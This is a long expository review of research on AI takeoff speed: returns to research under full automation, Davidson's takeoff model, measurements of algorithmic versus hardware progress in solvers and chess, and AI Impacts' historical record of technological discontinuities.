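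In this derivation, A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, but studies of AI progress usually measure training efficiency, or how much less computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues account for this difference by multiplying r by two further elasticities, which measure how much a model's capability responds to training efficiency and how much research effort responds to capability. Progress then accelerates without outside help if the product of all three is above 1. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, r has to exceed 2.

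### Outputs and inputs

To estimate r, researchers need a record of efficiency and a record of the effort that produced it. A study of efficiency alone, such as Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six kinds of algorithm, supplies only the numerator. Suppose that a program's efficiency doubles every year. The value of r still depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort grows by 50 per cent a year, r is about 1.7, and progress would speed up under full automation. If effort triples every year, r is about 0.63, and progress would slow down.

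The same arithmetic shows an error in Yudkowsky's argument about difficulty curves. He was right that rising difficulty makes progress slower than exponential when research effort is constant. But if effort has been growing exponentially, steady exponential progress is consistent with any positive value of β, including values high enough to prevent an explosion. Moore's law alone is therefore not enough to determine whether β is that high. Yudkowsky's Intel example does include both outputs and inputs, and in terms of the Jones equation it amounts to a claim that r was above 1 for chips.

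The quickest way to estimate r is to divide one average growth rate by the other. Erdil and colleagues consider this good enough for rough calculations, but it can mislead when λ is small or when growth has been uneven. It also leaves λ and β unknown, since steady growth determines only their ratio. Estimating them separately requires at least four dated measurements of efficiency, a record of the effort between those dates, and enough variation in growth to tell the two exponents apart. Noise in the data raises these requirements.

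Good records of research inputs are hard to find. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower r. Money is an awkward measure too, because part of any increase in the budget for researchers may go to higher wages rather than more research. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who estimated returns to research for several industries in 2020, wanted to include the falling price of light. They gave up because they could not count all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

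The output side can be just as uncertain, because researchers usually infer efficiency from a model and do not observe it directly. Erdil and colleagues cite China's productivity between 1978 and 2004. One set of economists put its growth at 3.6 per cent a year, while another, using different estimates of China's past output, got a figure near zero. In software, a new algorithm may also save a lot of computation on large problems and very little on small ones, so no single number describes the improvement.

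Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum test for any measure of research effort. It should fit the history of efficiency better than an equation with λ = 0, in which effort makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes. This does not show that research is useless, because a series that rises smoothly contains little information about what made it rise. An estimate of r from such data also depends heavily on the assumption that the Jones equation is right.

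### When machines do only part of the research

The threshold at r = 1 applies to complete automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out what happens before automation is complete in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), which had circulated since 2017. They divided research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and assumed that a surplus of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

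Suppose machines take over some more tasks and then automation stops. Research output jumps, but if ideas are getting harder to find, the long-run growth rate does not change. Machines keep becoming more plentiful, so the tasks that still need people limit growth. In the words of the paper's abstract, growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

If automation instead continues, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. When half the tasks are left, each gets twice as much human labour, and when a tenth are left, ten times as much. Effective research effort grows exponentially without any new researchers, and so does efficiency. Continuous automation of research can therefore produce steady growth, without an explosion, for as long as some tasks remain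 for people.

Aghion and colleagues also distinguished two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a definite date, as it does in the Jones equation when r is above 1 and machines do all the research. They showed that full automation can lead to either type, and that a singularity is possible even without full automation. In a footnote, they cite Yudkowsky's 2013 report among the works that had examined Type II mathematically.

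The main weakness of this model for the question Yudkowsky raised in 2013 is that it takes automation as given. It lets the user choose a path for the share of automated tasks and calculates the consequences. Better AI does not cause more automation in its equations, although that link is central to Yudkowsky's reinvestment argument. Aghion and colleagues said they had no strong grounds for choosing detailed assumptions about the link.

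### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He measured progress between these points in effective compute, which is the quality of AI software multiplied by the amount of computation in the largest training run. That amount depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how much developers spend.

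He divides a distance by a speed. For the distance, he guessed that training the more capable AI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. For the speed, he used Jones-type equations for both software and hardware research, together with a task model like that of Aghion and colleagues. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, which makes effective compute grow faster.

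Davidson reported the result in stages, which shows how much the feedback contributes. In his best-guess scenario, with people doing all the research, the transition takes about 12 years. Letting AI automate research and the wider economy cuts this to about 5. He then ran the model many times, drawing a value for each unknown from his range for it, and the median fell to about 3 years. The transition took 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. His personal estimate had the same median but a wider spread, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs as well as delays in training and deploying AI.

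He also guessed that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI matched human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks. He reasoned that such AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. The resulting speed-up depends on the exponents in the Jones equation. With λ = 1, ten times the effort makes progress ten times as fast at first, but with λ = 0.5 only about three times as fast. In both cases, a positive β reduces the speed-up as improvements get harder to find.

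### How much of the 2013 programme this fulfils

Yudkowsky's first step was to write each existing position as a set of curves and state which observations rule out the alternatives. Davidson did the first half of this for his own view. The three scenarios of 2013 also translate roughly into the Jones equation, with r below, near or well above 1. But the arguments of Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two participants in the original debate, do not fit it well. Hanson's was about growth across the whole economy, and Yudkowsky's relied on better mind designs that can solve problems no amount of computation would solve with the old ones. Davidson treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more computation and excludes new paradigms, so his model would need a different structure to represent Yudkowsky's position.

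The second step, a common model from which people with different views could build their own, has come closest to completion. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where Epoch AI has programmed Davidson's equations so that anyone can enter their own parameters and see the results. Someone who expects slow progress can find out which values would produce it. Yudkowsky also wanted a table of the historical observations that are hard to reconcile with each assumption, which the website does not provide.

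Davidson's many runs only partly match the third step. They give a probability for each answer, and he tested how much the results change with the inputs, but Yudkowsky wanted the probabilities to come from updating a wide range of models on the historical record. Davidson used history to estimate the returns to research, by dividing growth rates. The 10,000-fold distance, which greatly affects the answer, is a guess that he described as only weakly informed by evidence. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he acknowledges that most of his quantities are "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today".

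Erdil and colleagues came closer to the updating Yudkowsky had in mind, but only for the Jones equation. They started with a broad range of values for its exponents and revised them using past data. For each of four areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, their only data on output was an average growth rate.

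## How much did better algorithms contribute before deep learning?

Katja Grace collected the first measurements from the 2013 programme in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI published the same year. They cover programs that solve logic problems, play board games, factor large numbers and plan production. Grace reasoned that once the most capable minds are software, they can improve as quickly as their algorithms can. She therefore asked how fast algorithms had improved so far, whether they had done so smoothly or in jumps, and whether the gains had shrunk over time. Her figures came from competition results, rating lists, record tables, lecture slides and emails from researchers, and she called the report "a collection of first glances".

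Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Most of the improvement came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Software's share matters for Yudkowsky's question because an AI can rewrite its code without waiting for faster chips. If software had contributed only a few per cent of past progress, rewriting its code would have looked like a much less promising way for an AI to improve.

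### Grace's six domains

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send.

| Domain | Progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 19% less time each year on industrial and handcrafted problems, 2007–2011 | Little, since the competition's machines hardly changed |
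| Games | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Go: about one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half in both |
| Physics simulation | Algorithms sped up one kind of simulation ten-million-fold, 1970–1995 | A thousandfold in that case, about half of progress in others |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 | Unclear, since the computation spent on records rose about 10,000-fold after 1990 |
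| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year, 1991–2007 | None, since all versions apparently ran on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Accuracy at parsing sentences rose from about 90% in 1992 to 93% in 2008 | Not separated |

The SAT figure is one of the better ones, because Grace could compare 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Solution times fell by 24 per cent a year for the hardest problems, which had first taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9 per cent for those that had taken under a second. In her summary, Grace gives SAT progress as 5 to 15 per cent a year, although her own table shows 19 per cent.

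Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess to hardware, but this estimate is much weaker because her sources disagree about how much a faster processor helps. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to better computers, and its programs gained 120 points on average. After allowing for the extra processor cores and a new operating system, Grace estimated that doubling processor speed added 0 to 30 points. The figure on chess forums was 60. Older experiments suggested that each extra move of search depth added 200 points and took a sixfold increase in speed, which works out to about 77 points per doubling. If processors double in speed every 18 months, hardware could account for anything from none to all of the 50 points gained each year. Grace ruled out the top of that range because Rybka had gained about 200 points between versions on equivalent hardware.

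Where Grace had no direct test, she proposed estimating software's contribution by subtracting the known rate of hardware improvement from total progress. This estimate is too high if people also spent more on computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go and three other applications, and finds that designers increased their computing power faster than hardware improved.

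Grace also chose domains where progress was easy to measure, and she warned that people tend to report on algorithms that are improving quickly. The simulation figures, for instance, come from a report that argued for supporting large simulations. Machine learning showed the clearest diminishing returns. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had written that the best language and vision software tends to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly, but deep learning soon overturned that generalisation.

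The report contains almost no data on research effort. Grace explained that even when one person owns a chess program, nobody knows how many hours that person spends on it or how many of the ideas come from others. Robert Houdart, for example, developed the top-rated engine Houdini by himself, but said it would not be nearly as strong without techniques from two open-source engines. Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But, as with Moore's law, those doubling times depend on human researchers, and she acknowledged that superhuman researchers would probably make progress faster.

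In 2017, *Trends in algorithmic progress* by AI Impacts repeated the 50 to 100 per cent estimate "with low confidence" but did not re-examine it, so better evidence had to come from experiments.

### A SAT contest across twenty years

Grace had recommended running historical programs on modern machines, and AI Impacts later proposed controlled experiments of this kind. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) carried one out in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The table shows, for each group, how many of 200 problems at least one solver finished.

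| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

New hardware alone adds 37 problems to the original 87, and so does new software alone. Together they add 111, so the remaining 37 needed both improvements and can't be divided fairly between them. If we upgrade the hardware first, it gets credit for 37 problems and software for 74. If we upgrade the software first, the credit is reversed. Part of the remainder comes from the time limit, since two speed-ups that are each too small to bring a problem under 15 minutes may be enough together.

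Individual solvers show the same dependence. MapleSat19, which won the field's 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily to modern machines. The 1996 solver Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, solving 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

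### How the average is taken

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, made a similar comparison for mixed integer programming and for linear programming, which is easier and has no whole-number requirements. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and, for each problem, compared the fastest solver from each period. To measure hardware separately, they ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine.

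Hardware had become about 20 times faster for this work. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed integer programming. These factors multiply, to about 180 and 1,000, so they are best compared by counting doublings. Hardware speed doubled 4.3 times, while algorithm speed doubled 3.2 times for linear programming and 5.6 times for mixed integer programming. Algorithms therefore contributed about 73 per cent as much as hardware for linear programming and 130 per cent as much for mixed integer programming, close to Grace's range. These figures don't fully separate algorithms from hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor threads, while the old ones mostly used one.

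The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations of solver could finish within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a modern computer, and the new ones needed 104 seconds on average for these. Including such failures makes the speed-up depend on the time limit. When Koch and colleagues counted each failure as the full time allowed, they got a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. By adding penalties for failure, they could get over 8,000.

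This helps explain a large disagreement about earlier progress. Grace's figure of a doubling every year from 1991 to 2007 implies that the solver CPLEX became about 65,000 times faster. Her source, the solver developer Robert Bixby, measured the gain from each version to the next. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi, who compared the first and last of those versions directly and found that the last was on average only 68 times faster. The 1991 version solved just 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit, so Lodi's figure is almost certainly too low, by an unknown amount.

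The choice of examples affects these estimates as much as the method of averaging. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. Their best-known example was a production-planning problem that a computer could solve 43 million times faster after 15 years, with a factor of 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from software. Slides from Gurobi (2017), the solver company that Bixby co-founded, show the same problem taking 1.5 hours with CPLEX's 1997 version and 59 seconds with its 2003 version. Grace thought the example was very likely chosen for its large speed-up. Its software gain implies a doubling every year, whereas the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for linear programming is about 12 per cent a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that Gurobi's chief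 executive designed and analysed the benchmark behind a 21-year series of linear-programming gains, and had an incentive to show rapid progress.

### Chess and handwriting on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well a modern chess engine would have played on the computers of the 1990s. Hippke simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the engine Stockfish 8 could examine. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware and fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The simulation favours Stockfish in one respect, because he did not reduce its memory to what a 1994 machine would have had.

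The reverse test is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched the 1990s engine Rebel 6 against a current Stockfish for 1,000 games. Stockfish won them all, so the result doesn't show how much weaker Rebel was. Published ratings allow a rough estimate. Rebel 6 had 2,415 points on a 90 MHz Pentium, a somewhat faster machine than the simulated 486. Stockfish 8 was about 435 points stronger on similar hardware, and gained another 550 from modern hardware. By this calculation, software contributed about 80 per cent as much as hardware, again within Grace's range, although the ratings come from different tests and may not be fully comparable.

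In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the same idea on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, and misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. The original data had been lost, so he rebuilt a similar set from a later collection.

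He then added methods developed since 1989, including a different measure of error, slightly shifted copies of the training images, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Errors fell from 82 to 32. The finished network ran as fast as before, but training took almost four times as long, which would have been nearly 12 days in 1989. With about seven times as many training images, errors fell to 54 using the original methods and 24 using the new ones. These results are error counts, so they cannot be compared directly with a 3,000-fold gain in speed, but they show that researchers in 1989 could have used some later ideas on the computers they had.

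### Why the typical algorithm may have improved very little

All these experiments concern problems that many people had worked hard on for decades. To get a broader sample, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They identified 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list.

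They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. One of the problems was to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers soon reduced this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, this cut the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion in five years. There has been no improvement since, because any method has to read every number.

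Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because an early method needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not. The results for the rest depend on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
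| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The improvements were also large but rare, averaging 1.44 per family after the first algorithm, whereas Grace had found small and frequent ones. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, parallel computing and any gain that does not change the worst case. A SAT solver that still needs exponentially many steps in the worst case would count as no better, however much faster it had become on real problems. Modern solvers improved in this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes decades of incremental additions to mixed integer solvers, none of which alone explains the overall speed-up. Grace also averaged over many problems, so even a large jump on a few of them became a small step in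 the average.

Sherry and Thompson found that progress had slowed. During the 1970s, 34 per cent of the known algorithm families improved, and the share fell in later decades. They could not tell whether this was because many algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, because the remaining improvements were harder to find, or because researchers had moved to approximate methods. The distinction matters for an intelligence explosion because more research effort can find difficult improvements but cannot improve an algorithm that is already optimal.

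### Does better hardware produce better algorithms?

Grace's draft reported similar rates of progress in hardware and software. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked why both should improve at almost the same unusual speed when they are developed so differently. He pointed out that huge companies make hardware through large, coordinated research programmes, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy each other.

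Hanson considered several common causes. One, which he thought roughly fitted what he had heard from the field, was that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need fast computers to explore them. He later added a second version, in which people already know the better algorithms but these are only useful on larger machines. In both versions software progress depends on hardware progress, and he concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

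Sherry and Thompson's results make the similar rates of algorithmic and hardware progress less puzzling. If half of all algorithm families barely improve and a seventh improve far faster than hardware, the two rates do not generally match. They may match in Grace's domains partly because people chose to measure problems that were still hard, important and improving.

Some evidence supports the second version, that new algorithms need larger machines. MapleSat19 did badly on the 1999 computer. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older engines shrank on very slow machines. He also found that a chess engine based on a neural network needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor, although such engines can beat conventional ones on modern hardware. Karpathy ran out of improvements for the 1989 network because many later inventions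 help only in much larger ones. In the 2012 image-recognition contest, Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15 per cent of images wrong, while everyone else got 25 per cent wrong. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun wrote that the team had used his "good old convolutional net", and that graphics processors had made it fast enough to train in about a week.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Glucose and Stockfish far outperform their predecessors on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on how much of the progress in chess engines comes from adapting to bigger computers.

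Crossover experiments provide much less evidence for or against the first version, that researchers need fast computers to discover better algorithms. They show that Stockfish would have run well on a 1994 desktop, but not that anyone could have developed it with 1994 computers. Hanson did make a prediction that could be checked against history. Because single processors had almost stopped getting faster, algorithms that work through one step at a time should also improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms should keep improving as before.

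The record since then is mixed. According to Gurobi's slides, linear programming algorithms improved little after 2004, about when processor speeds levelled off, as Hanson's theory predicts. But also according to the slides, practitioners regard linear programming as solved, so people may have stopped working on it. Mixed integer solvers ran on the same computers and continued to improve. Koch and colleagues put the solvers' algorithmic gains at 22 per cent a year over two decades, and wrote that new releases were still bringing significant improvements after hardware speed-ups had "gone mostly stale". They also found that hardware and algorithms had begun to work against each other, because most new methods reduce the number of cases a solver has to check, while new processors mainly help by checking more cases at once.

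This counts against a tight link between single-processor speed and the discovery of algorithms. A looser link is still possible, because developers can use many processors to test a new idea on thousands of problems at once, and the supply of processors kept growing. A decisive test would have to restrict the computers researchers use to develop an algorithm, rather than the computer that runs the finished program. Forecasts for modern AI face the same uncertainty. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that fast software progress may be hard to achieve without larger training runs, but calls the evidence shaky.

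## Has technology usually advanced smoothly or in jumps?

Yudkowsky had asked whether growth in the early stages of an intelligence explosion would be smooth or jerky. The six domains Grace studied had improved fairly smoothly, but all six involved software improved by human programmers. With no intelligence explosion to observe, AI Impacts spent 2015 to 2020 looking for sudden jumps across the history of technology, from pyramids to superconductors. It used their frequency as a starting point for estimating how likely a jump in AI is.

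AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains why this question matters for AI. An AI that arrived in a large jump would be more likely to come sooner than people predicted, shift power abruptly and be dangerous. If such a jump is likely, researchers should study how to prepare and what warnings to expect, instead of working out when present trends will reach human level.

### Jumps and chain reactions

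Yudkowsky asked a different question, about a system that uses its gains to improve itself. AI Impacts collected records of what human engineers had built, and a jump in such a record is no evidence of reinvestment. In 1918 a German gun raised the altitude record about sixfold, but it did not improve its designers' ability to design guns. Reinvestment need not produce a jump either, because in the Jones equation with r above 1, growth accelerates along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky had seen part of this difficulty when he remarked that a heap of uranium bricks is "insufficiently smooth for policy purposes", although its behaviour is physically continuous.

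*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguished the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky had used as his main illustration, from the invention of the atomic bomb, a standard example of a sudden advance. The two are easy to confuse, but the chain reaction happens within a single pile of uranium, while the historical jump happened in explosives as a whole. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective.

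Grace argued that the nuclear chain reaction does not explain the historical jump in explosive power, since older explosives also work by chain reactions. The difference was the source of energy. Nuclear reactions release energy on a very different scale from chemical ones, with nothing in between in nature. She saw no obvious gap of this kind in AI.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts offered bounties for examples of jumps in technology, and Discover magazine reported payments of $50 to $500 for strong ones. The researchers also asked on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They gathered about ninety suggestions but left around fifty unexamined or unfinished, often for lack of data. They ended with 21 case studies covering 38 trends, although Grace's summary also gives the number of trends as 37.

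AI Impacts expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts called a lead of at least ten years a discontinuity and a lead of at least a hundred years a large discontinuity.

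Estimating the earlier rate of progress requires judgement. For each new record, a researcher decided whether earlier progress looked like a straight line or an exponential curve, and which year to measure it from. Many jumps looked large only because the earlier data were sparse or erratic, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. AI Impacts called the jumps that did "robust".

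Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, it does not count a jump that only brings a technology back to its trend, such as a century's worth of progress made at once after a century of standstill. It would therefore leave out part of the "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern that Yudkowsky expected from self-improving systems.

### The atomic bomb, step by step

The measure here is the relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT needed to do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. The record in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) runs from gunpowder, around the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, the most effective explosive before the bomb, in 1942. Standard tables put gunpowder at 0.55 and hexanitrobenzene at 1.8. The calculation then goes as follows:

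1. Effectiveness rose 3.3-fold in 1,142 years. At a steady exponential rate, that is about 0.1 per cent a year, or one doubling every 670 years.
2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. This is 2,500 times the factor for hexanitrobenzene, or 11.3 doublings.
3. At the old rate, 11.3 doublings take about 7,500 years. Only three years had passed, which makes no difference to the rounded result.

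AI Impacts gives around 7,000 years, which is also the result if gunpowder's factor is 0.5 instead of 0.55. This estimate slightly understates the jump because the bomb's mass includes its casing and machinery, while the other figures are for the explosive alone.

The choice of curve affects the answer far more. Without the gunpowder point, or with a straight line instead of an exponential, AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years. With the numbers above, a straight line gives about four million years. The jump was enormous in every case, but the number of years means little by itself.

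The jump also disappears if we measure the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, an additional Fat Man-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises this to $111,000. A ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400 in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and the atomic bomb price comes from a pilot's answer to an admiral just before take-off. But there is no sign that early nuclear weapons delivered energy more cheaply than conventional explosives.

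AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most tend to rise smoothly because people search hard for ways to improve them and usually find plenty of small ones. Armies care about explosive power per kilogram, but less than they care about power per dollar.

Funding is another possible cause of the jump. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's GDP on it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* considers whether the United States spent this much because it could already foresee a large jump, in which case physics and funding are not rival explanations.

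### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century and another 53 that caused smaller or less robust jumps. Of those 53, five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. In the other 48 cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure from it to be remarkable.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
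|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
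| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered much less than their size in years of progress suggests. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

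Several famous inventions, by contrast, caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not bring American syphilis deaths down ten years ahead of trend, and they began falling fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. Penicillin was hardly more effective than the drug it replaced, though much less unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor and US cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but neither output nor price clearly jumped.

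The two AI trends in the collection were also smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest for Hinton's team, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years old. Computer chess improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out. The Swedish rating list moved to faster computers that year, so some of the lead may reflect the new machines rather than better programs.

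### How common jumps are, and what causes them

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large robust jump. Averaged across trends, such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year and accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

The number of jumps depended heavily on what was measured. Sixteen trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its job, and they had two jumps in total, neither large. Progress in useful AI capabilities probably resembles these six trends, which is a reason to expect it to be smooth, though six is a small sample.

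Grace also described how steady progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast. Missiles faced a stricter threshold, because an unpowered projectile cannot cross an ocean unless it starts out at thousands of miles an hour. Somebody tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the resulting jump in crossing speed.

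The same might happen when AI takes over a task. Grace mentions a persistent idea that once an AI can do something at all, it can do it fast. If AI systems improve steadily but still need human help to finish a research project, the first one that can finish a project alone might work much faster than any person. The speed of research would then jump even though the underlying abilities had improved steadily.

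### Objections to the record as a guide to AI

AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its 32 per cent is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to correct for this by using a list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the list. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 out of 50, and rounded this to a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump.

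A researcher on the AI Impacts project checked Sempere's guess of a third against the cases that both he and AI Impacts had studied. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. This supports his guess, though seven cases are too few to support it strongly. Some of his entries, such as robotics, also cover many separate technologies, and a broad field is more likely to contain a jump than a single technology is.

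Sempere raised from 10 to 30 per cent his estimate of the chance that AI is a technology that advances in jumps. If it is, he put the chance of a jump at about 2 per cent a year. He said that he had not reached these figures in a principled way, and that such rates might apply only while humans do the research. Yudkowsky's question is about what happens after humans stop doing the research, so no survey of past inventions can settle it.

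A second objection is that the size of a jump, and even whether there was one, depends on the measure and the curve. British warships grew along something closer to a hyperbola, the curve that the Jones equation gives when r is above 1. This hyperbola reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against it, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400. Ships then stopped following the curve, and by many measures nobody built a larger one than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The hyperbola had fitted earlier ship sizes very well, so a hyperbola that fits past AI progress may also fail to predict what comes next.

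Some critics conclude that the distinction between smooth progress and jumps is useless, because with enough hindsight somebody can always find a measure on which progress was smooth. AI Impacts looked for smooth measures because forecasters can extend them and avoid surprises. But the critics are right about the hardest case, nuclear weapons. No government in 1944 could have inferred from a steady price per ton of explosive that a single aircraft could soon destroy a city. The differences in mass between atomic nuclei, which physicists had measured, would have been a better guide to the power of a bomb than any trend in explosives.

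People also disagree about which past technologies AI resembles. If AI advances mainly through larger versions of existing systems, it is most like ships and buildings, and whether progress jumps depends largely on how suddenly somebody decides to spend more. If it advances through new principles, it is more like lasers and nuclear weapons. The language model GPT-3 is a difficult case because it had ten times as many parameters as the largest model released a few months earlier, but its accuracy at predicting text continued an existing trend.

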